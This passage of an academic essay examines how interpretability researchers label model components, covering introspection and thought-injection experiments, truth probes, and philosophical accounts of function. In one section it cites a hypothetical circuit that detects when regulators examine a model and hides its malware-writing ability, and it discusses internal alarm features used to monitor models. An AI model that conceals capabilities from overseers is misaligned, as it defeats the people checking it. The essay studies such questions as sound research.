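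Until someone runs the full experiment, "switch on a default answer" is the best name for the gate features in Gemma-3 27B. The gate heads that Zou and colleagues found also work as a switch, between answering "none" and naming a position. The evidence carriers together can fairly be called a detector of unusual activations, at least for the kinds of concept tested. The router heads come closest to registering a fact about the model's internal state, because the text is the same in every run and only the altered position differs. "Altered-position head" would describe what they do in this task without implying that they monitor anything else.

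The table leaves out one kind of monitor. Singh and colleagues point out that a monitor could detect the content of the model's states but not their origin. Such a component would respond equally to an injected thought about granite and to one caused by the prompt. Researchers would need a different test to distinguish it from an ordinary granite feature.

They also argue that accuracy tests cannot settle whether a model monitors itself. A simple rule that reports tampering whenever an activation vector gets too long might be right every time. By the definition used here, whether such a rule is a monitor depends on what else uses its signal. If the signal only produces the sentence "my activations were altered", the label "length detector" predicts everything the rule does. The label "monitor" would predict more if the signal also led the model to recheck a calculation or discard a doubtful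 answer. None of these studies tested the gates or the router heads for such uses.

### Predicting labels taken from activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) looked for monitoring without injecting anything. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain or body activity by watching live readings of it. They measured a model's activations along a chosen direction as it read short texts, and split the texts into two groups by the result. They then gave the model labelled examples from both groups and asked it to label new texts. Success would mean the model can predict something about its own activations.

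The direction might come from a probe for unethical behaviour, trained on sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". Singh and colleagues note that a model could do well just by recognising unethical behaviour in the text. When they trained the probe on shuffled labels, its direction no longer matched any obvious topic, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

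Ji-An and colleagues also used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For these components, Singh and colleagues trained probes on the model's input vectors for the words, before any layer had processed them. The probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the task doesn't require access to later activations.

These controls show only that the model could have succeeded without monitoring. Failure on the test with shuffled labels is also hard to interpret, because a model might have access to its activations and still be unable to work out an arbitrary direction from a limited number of examples.

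Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to conflicts between what a model knows and what a prompt claims. For example, a prompt might say that according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York. For each candidate answer $b$, they measured how strongly it was present while the model reasoned:

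$$\mathrm{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{N L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning and $L$ is the number of layers. To calculate $\psi$, they separately prompted the model to describe something and inserted the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ into that prompt. $\psi$ is 1 if the model then mentions $b$, and 0 otherwise. They call the average "belief dominance". "Belief" is itself a role label, which they define as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input.

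The models then had to predict from examples whether an answer's dominance was in the lowest, middle or highest group. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time, against a third for guessing. But probes that received only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the rest of the prompt, were right 50% to 57% of the time. A name's frequency may affect both how well the model has learned it and how easily a prompt can override what the model learned.

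The probes had an advantage in this comparison, because they learned from up to 450 examples while the models had 30, but the result still shows that the names contain enough information for the task. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. When they injected a vector for the false answer, the model raised its estimate of that answer's dominance and lowered its estimate for the true one, so the estimates depend on internal states and not just on the text. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating dominance from the names would react in the same way, because the injection alters its representation of one of the names. Researchers could instead compare cases where the names are the same but the dominance differs, so that the names give no clue.

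### Terms taken from human thought

Models learn to write about thinking from people's descriptions of it. Lindsey acknowledges that a model could imitate the many examples of introspection in its training data, and his prompt supplies the word "thoughts". When Opus 4.1 described an injected concept as standing out unnaturally, it may have been embellishing. Lindsey says only the report of an injection and the name of the concept can be checked.

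The format of the conversation matters too. Macar and colleagues also set the experiment in a story about an AI reporting its internal state and in a dialogue between two named characters, and in both the model tended to make up detections. When a story is about an AI examining its own mind, the natural continuation is that the AI finds something, whatever the model's activations are.

The comparison between injection and control trials holds despite this objection, because the text is the same in both and any consistent difference must come from the activations. The objection applies more to the choice of label. A researcher who calls a component a monitor because the model writes "I detect an injected thought" is relying on the model's wording, which comes from people. In the task that Zou and colleagues used, the model can only answer with a position or "none", so there is less to misread.

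"Global workspace" is another role borrowed from the study of the mind. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the term to language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Zou and colleagues say that work characterises which representations a model can put into words.

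The label "workspace" implies more than that a model can put a representation into words. A representation that only the last layer uses could affect what a model says without being available to any other part of it. To show that a representation is in a workspace, researchers would have to change it and find that several unrelated abilities change accordingly, such as answering a question about it, using it in a calculation and recalling it later. Global workspace theory also holds that a workspace has limited capacity, so adding one item should tend to push out another. If a set of representations passes only the test of verbal report, "reportable" is a more accurate label.

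## Whether the epistemic and ontological distinction settles disputes over roles

Two researchers might disagree over whether the gate features in Gemma-3 27B should be called monitors. They could disagree about what the features do, or agree about that and disagree about what a monitor is. Philosophers use "epistemic" for questions about what people know or have reason to believe, and "ontological" or "ontic" for questions about what exists. Searle, Kroes and Brey each use these words to draw a different distinction.

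### Three distinctions in similar words

Searle distinguishes an epistemic and an ontological sense of "subjective" and "objective". In Vaccari's summary, the epistemic sense applies to judgements. "Rubens is a great painter" is subjective, and "Descartes was born in 1596" is objective. The ontological sense applies to things. A pain is subjective because it exists only if someone feels it, whereas a mountain is objective because it exists whatever anyone thinks.

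Searle's distinction allows claims about roles to be right or wrong even if roles exist only in relation to researchers' interests. An attention head's role would then be ontologically subjective, but a claim about it could still be epistemically objective, so a researcher who got it wrong couldn't defend it as a matter of opinion. However, the distinction doesn't specify what a component must be like to have a role, or what evidence would show that it has one.

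Kroes distinguishes two kinds of theory. An epistemic theory gives the conditions under which someone can justifiably ascribe a function, and an ontological theory gives the conditions for having one. Their general forms are roughly:

- Epistemic: an agent *A* is justified in ascribing the function of φ-ing to an object *X*, relative to *R*, if *A* has justified beliefs that *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ.
- Ontological: *X* has the function of φ-ing, relative to *S*, if *X* satisfies the conditions *O*₁, …, *O*ⱼ.

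*R* and *S* stand for whatever the function is relative to, such as a use plan, a group of users or a system that contains *X*.

In the ontological form, an induction head has a function if it meets the three conditions of the causal-role account. The epistemic form requires good reason to believe that the head meets them, which researchers can get from tests with random tokens and from ablation. Either form can be satisfied without the other, since a head can meet the conditions before anyone studies it, and misleading test results can justify someone in ascribing a function that the head doesn't have.

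Kroes sees little point in an ontological theory, at least for engineers, if nobody could ever know the functions it describes. But such a theory can leave some functions unknowable in practice. For example, if an object's function depends on its designer's intentions, the function may be impossible to establish once every record of those intentions has disappeared. The selected-effects account could raise the same problem for trained networks. If the developers delete the checkpoints and training data, a head may have a function that nobody can now establish.

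Brey writes about what computers do for their users. A computer has an epistemic function when it supports someone's thinking, and an ontic function when it generates a virtual or social environment, such as a simulated landscape that a player can explore or a website where a click can count as buying something or placing a bet. The same computer may have both functions. The Xerox Star, an early computer with a graphical interface, simulated a desktop mainly so that people could handle information more easily.

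Brey's distinction has little relevance to components, because the same induction head could copy names whether a language model is checking a contract for one user or running a text adventure for another. Kroes's distinction is relevant, because anyone who defends a role label has to say what the role consists in and what evidence supports the label.

### Where Kroes's distinction helps

Kroes writes about screwdrivers and televisions and doesn't apply his distinction to disputes between interpretability researchers. The distinction is more useful for some of these disputes than for others.

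Sometimes researchers agree on what a label requires but have different evidence about whether a component meets the requirement. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recount a dispute about lie detection that began this way. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that the probes often learned features that correlated with truth in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. Anyone who says a probe reads truth should expect it to work on new topics, so this part of the dispute is epistemic. Kroes's distinction identifies the kind of disagreement, but only new data can resolve it, and Marks and Tegmark later built datasets to test whether such probes generalise.

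The same exchange contained another disagreement, about what a belief is. Azaria and Mitchell had described their aim as extracting the model's "internal belief", and Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state is a belief only if the system uses it to guide behaviour. A more accurate probe can't answer that objection. Marks and Tegmark also changed activations along the directions they had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This result is relevant to both disagreements, but someone who had not separated them might think that a more accurate probe would settle both.

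Researchers can also agree about everything a component does but use different criteria for applying the same word. Williams and colleagues imagine a circuit that detects when regulators are examining a model and hides the model's ability to write malware. Under the standard philosophical definition, deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief. A weaker definition counts a model as deceptive if it keeps giving answers that users will predictably misunderstand, whatever is going on inside it. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether to call the circuit deceptive.

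Kroes's distinction resolves the verbal part of this dispute. The two researchers have specified different ontological conditions, and once they say so, they no longer contradict each other. They still have to choose a definition and, if they choose the standard one, find out whether the model has intentions. Williams and colleagues point out that anyone who hopes to detect deception from a model's internals presupposes a notion of deception for which internal states matter. This gives interpretability researchers a reason not to settle for the weaker definition.

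Agreeing on a circuit's label wouldn't tell developers whether to remove it. Besides the circuit that hides malware, Williams and colleagues imagine one that withholds public figures' home addresses and one that withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain in order to send them to emergency care. They warn that interpretability methods might flag all three as the same deceptive mechanism. "Withholds information" would be an accurate label for all three, but developers should remove only the one that hides malware.

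Engineers have a similar problem with the word "function". According to Kroes, some tie it to a device's physical behaviour and others to what people want from the device. Chandrasekaran and Josephson call these the device-centric and environment-centric views. An engineer can use either without contradicting the other, as long as colleagues know which one the engineer means.

A third kind of dispute arises when researchers choose different tasks. Han-yu Wang found a head that worked against the right answer under two families of rules and helped slightly with opposites, so one researcher might call it a canceller and another a helper. Vaccari reports that Houkes and his co-workers considered artefacts that play different roles for different people. If those roles were intrinsic properties, one object could be both A and not A, so they concluded that functions can't easily be intrinsic. Kroes's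 general forms avoid the contradiction by including the phrase "relative to *S*", which lets the head have one function relative to the rules and another relative to opposites. Both the epistemic and ontological forms can include such a phrase, so the difference between the two kinds of theory plays no part in avoiding the contradiction.

The same solution works when researchers have different containing systems in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers in the field explain models, whereas people use systems that combine a model with other software. If a product deletes repeated passages before showing an answer, an induction head could contribute to what the model writes but not to what the user reads.

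Disputes over replacement values are harder to settle. The heads that Han-yu Wang called writers seemed to help accuracy when zeros replaced their outputs and to harm it when averages replaced them. If "writer" means a head that helps with the task, the two replacements measure the same thing and give conflicting evidence. If it means a head that does better than a particular replacement, the replacement is part of *S*, and both results can be correct. Kroes's distinction doesn't determine which meaning is right, but researchers who use it must say whether the replacement is part of their evidence or part of the role.

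The distinction is least useful when several explanations fit equally well. In the small XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, neurons perfectly matched the steps of two different procedures on all four possible inputs. Under Kroes's distinction, researchers' inability to choose between the procedures is a fact about their evidence, and doesn't imply that the network uses both or that it uses no definite procedure. But the distinction doesn't help them choose. They can settle the dispute by experiment if some new intervention would have different results under the two procedures. Otherwise, they agree about everything the network does and would do, and it is hard to say what they still disagree about.

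### A rhyme that nothing uses

Suppose a model is writing a couplet and a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, but ablating, patching or steering that activation never changes the model's output. Ma and Rui found something close to this in two large models, where patching the line break almost never changed the rhyme. None of the philosophers behind the main accounts of function discusses such a case, but these accounts have fairly clear implications for it.

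| Account | Does the state have the function of producing the rhyme? | How it could have another function |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | No, because it contributes nothing to the rhyme | As part of a larger system that includes the probe |
| Selected-effects | Only if training kept it for helping with rhymes | If training kept it for a different effect |
| Belief-based (McLaughlin) | Yes, if someone's beliefs and desires confer that function on it | If someone's beliefs and desires confer a different one |
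| ICE | No, in the version that requires a real capacity | Under a published plan for reading the rhyme in advance |

On a causal-role account, the state's function depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Relative to the model alone, the state has no function in producing rhymes. But the model, the probe and a screen together can show a researcher the rhyme before the model writes it, and the state contributes to that capacity. The claim that the state "has the function of indicating the rhyme" may therefore be true relative to this larger system but false relative to the model alone.

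On the selected-effects account, we can't determine the state's function from the present facts alone, because it depends on whether the state once lowered the loss, as the idle head did, or never did, like the plural feature.

McLaughlin's account makes the experiments irrelevant, because only people's beliefs and desires determine the state's function. Kroes adds that a theory of justified ascription must be less permissive, or any claim about a function would be as good as any other. On McLaughlin's account, a researcher could still discover which function a colleague had conferred on the state, but by asking the colleague rather than by examining the model.

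The ICE account shows how someone can justifiably ascribe a function to a component that does not have it. For example, a team might test only the probe but publish instructions for changing a poem's rhyme by altering the state. If a good probe score were enough to justify the belief that this works, then under the original version of the account, a reader could justifiably ascribe to the state the function of controlling the rhyme. Vermaas's later version requires the state to have that capacity, so a state without it would not have the function. If the team had instead published a plan for forecasting rhymes from the state, the state could have a function under either version.

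Philosophers who write about representation reach a similar verdict. Adapting criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that activations represent a property only if three conditions hold:

- Information: the activations correlate with the property, so a probe can read it.
- Use: the model relies on that information, so removing it makes the model worse at the task.
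- Misrepresentation: inserting activations that carry the information into another run makes the model more likely to mistake the input for one with that property.

The rhyme state meets only the information condition. Williams and colleagues also separate the content of a state from a system's attitude towards it. Believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, although both concern the same situation. A probe can at best identify content, such as "rhymes with *rain*". The label "planner" also implies that the model uses this content to produce a future rhyme.

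For predicting the model, the disagreement between the accounts matters less than it seems. Someone who uses the label "carries the coming rhyme" will correctly predict what a probe finds, while someone who uses "planner" will wrongly predict that changing the state changes the poem. Researchers should still be slow to call a state inert, because another component may have compensated for the change, or the state may matter only in kinds of verse that nobody tested.

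### Functions that engineers assign after training

Suppose engineers find a feature that is usually active when a model writes insecure code, and connect it to an alarm that alerts a human reviewer. Deciding to use the feature this way is a function assignment in Kroes's sense. If the alarm works, the feature has a warning function, which it got much as a stone in a brook becomes a stepping stone.

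People can still be right or wrong about such a function, as Kroes's archaeologist can be about what an old tool was for. An outside auditor could find out that the engineers use this feature as an alarm, or could wrongly conclude that they had stopped using it.

The assignment also sets a standard for malfunction, which trained components otherwise lack. If the feature stays inactive while the model writes insecure code, it has failed as an alarm, even if nothing has gone wrong in the model. For example, the feature may respond to old software libraries that often appear in insecure code, and this program may not have used any.

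The alarm's success doesn't show what the feature does in the model. Even the unused rhyme state could serve as an alarm for a particular rhyme. Whether the model uses the feature matters if developers later fine-tune it. Fine-tuning adjusts weights according to their effect on the output, so it creates no pressure to preserve a state that doesn't affect the output. The state could change until the alarm stopped working, while the model went on writing insecure code. If the feature helps to produce the code, fine-tuning is less likely to disable the alarm and leave the behaviour intact, though the model could develop another way to produce the code.

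A steering handle is better evidence of a causal role, because raising the feature changes the output. But a feature that makes answers polite when raised may not do so at its usual level. To find out, engineers would have to lower it during ordinary use and see whether the answers became less polite.

Assigning a function to a component can eventually affect whether it stays in the model. If engineers shrink the model by removing unneeded features, but keep one because the alarm relies on it, then that feature is there because it warns them. On some versions of the selected-effects account, warning could become its proper function. Warning would still be a function in the engineers' safety procedure, not in the model's computation.

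Vaccari complains that philosophers of artefacts mistake claims about beliefs for claims about objects, and it is easy to make the same mistake with features. A team that uses a feature to look for insecure code may call it "the insecure-code detector", and a reader may then assume that the model itself uses the feature to detect insecure code.

### Whether roles exist before anyone describes them

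Realists about component functions hold that a network's parts have their roles whether or not anyone describes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a related view about explanations. They argue that a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, namely its computations over learned representations. They call the idealised version the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. A researcher's explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the model's internal steps.

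Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" and "epistemic" in yet another sense, for two kinds of explanation. An ontic explanation refers only to real things, while an epistemic one may help people predict something without describing what exists. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a sequence of causes but isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist. They require mechanistic explanations of networks to be ontic as well as causal.

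They don't count an explanation by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", as causal-mechanistic. They don't discuss role labels in these terms, but "this head is for moving names" seems to be an explanation by purpose, while "this head copies names to the output" describes a causal step. Their realism therefore gives more support to the claim that a component has certain effects than to the claim that one of those effects is its purpose.

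Their main argument for realism adapts the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. A theory that makes accurate new predictions is probably close to true, and the things it describes probably exist, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Some role labels have led to accurate new predictions. Wang and colleagues, for example, correctly predicted from their account of GPT-2 that repeating the right name would cause errors.

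The XOR network shows a limit of this argument. Incompatible explanations fitted the network perfectly, and at most one of them could match a unique ur-explanation. A realist can reply that the network has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can't be tested on new ones, and fitting all four is not much of an achievement. That seems right, and it suggests that the argument supports a label only to the extent that the label has succeeded where its rivals would have failed.

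Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness in two ways that don't quite agree. The first requires the explanation's intermediate activations to closely match the model's, so an explanation that left out the unused rhyme state would be less faithful than one that included it. The second requires the explanation to match the model's causal structure, so leaving out a state with no effects would not make it less faithful. The causal definition suits role labels better. Bernas and colleagues preserved most of a model's predictions while reproducing its activations very poorly, which shows how far the two standards can diverge.

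Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single activity or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They accept that different purposes may require different decompositions, a view known as explanatory pluralism. An engineer who wants to control an output might work with whole attention heads, while someone looking for deception might need features.

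Pluralism doesn't make every decomposition acceptable. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes two steps that scientists take to find a mechanism. In functional decomposition they divide a task into simpler operations, and in localisation they look for the parts that perform them. Localisation commits them to showing that something in the system performs each operation. Writing a couplet can sensibly be divided into choosing a rhyme, keeping track of it and fitting the line to it, but this analysis doesn't show that a model has a component for each step, or that it takes those steps at all.

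Rabiza also says it may not be clear how a network's structures qualify as the "entities" in a mechanism, which leaves an open question for realists. He assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of parts of the physical hardware, and a feature's connection to hardware is even less direct. Researchers may not need to settle this question to assign role labels, since they can raise or lower a feature's activation and measure the result whatever kind of entity it is.

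### How much depends on the investigator

Carl Craver argues in "Functions and Mechanisms: A Perspectivalist View" (2013) that describing a thing's function always involves a perspective, because someone has to pick out the effects that matter from everything the thing does. Craver writes about biology and neuroscience, but labeling the role of a component in an AI system involves the same choice. An auditor might say that a circuit's function is to hide the model's skill at writing malware, while an engineer trying to reduce costs might say that its function is to shorten answers, and both could be real effects of the circuit.

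An investigator's perspective helps to determine which question a label answers, but once researchers have chosen a model, a capacity and a comparison, the network's behaviour determines whether the answer is correct. The unused rhyme state counts against the more extreme view that perspective also determines what the effects are, because researchers' interest in rhymes would not give that state an effect on them.

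Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this despite their realism. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. A rough explanation may be enough for steering a model, but guaranteeing its safety requires a more exact one.

They also argue that explanations depend on the investigator's theory. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that only a few features are active at once and that each lies along a direction. Some of the features they find may reflect those assumptions more than the model. Researchers could check by looking for the same role with a method that makes different assumptions. If that method finds no such component, the label may describe something the first method produced.

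Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a way to be a realist about descriptions without requiring a single correct one. Dennett says that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than a list of every element. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, move across the grid while keeping their shape. The rule mentions only cells, but someone who knows about gliders can predict a great deal without calculating each cell.

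By this standard, a description can capture a real pattern without being perfect. "Copy suppression" is a short description that accounts for most of one head's effect on GPT-2's predictions, though not for exactly when or how strongly the head acts. Dennett also allows that two people could see different patterns in the same data and both predict successfully, with different errors. He doubts that there must be a further fact about which of them is right. That may be the most reasonable conclusion about the two explanations of the XOR network if no intervention can distinguish them.

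Dennett's standard doesn't justify every label that fits some data, because it matters which data the description compresses. "Active on 'cat'" can capture a real pattern in the activations of a network with random weights, and "carries the coming rhyme" captures a real activation pattern in the unused state. But "planner" is meant to capture a pattern in how the model would respond to interventions, and there is no such pattern for the unused state.

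People also want more from a label than efficient description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression too, but they note that zipping a file doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. Two labels with the same overall accuracy can also be wrong about different cases. A short label might be right about nearly all ordinary text, but an auditor might reasonably prefer a long one that predicts what the component does when the model's output conceals something.
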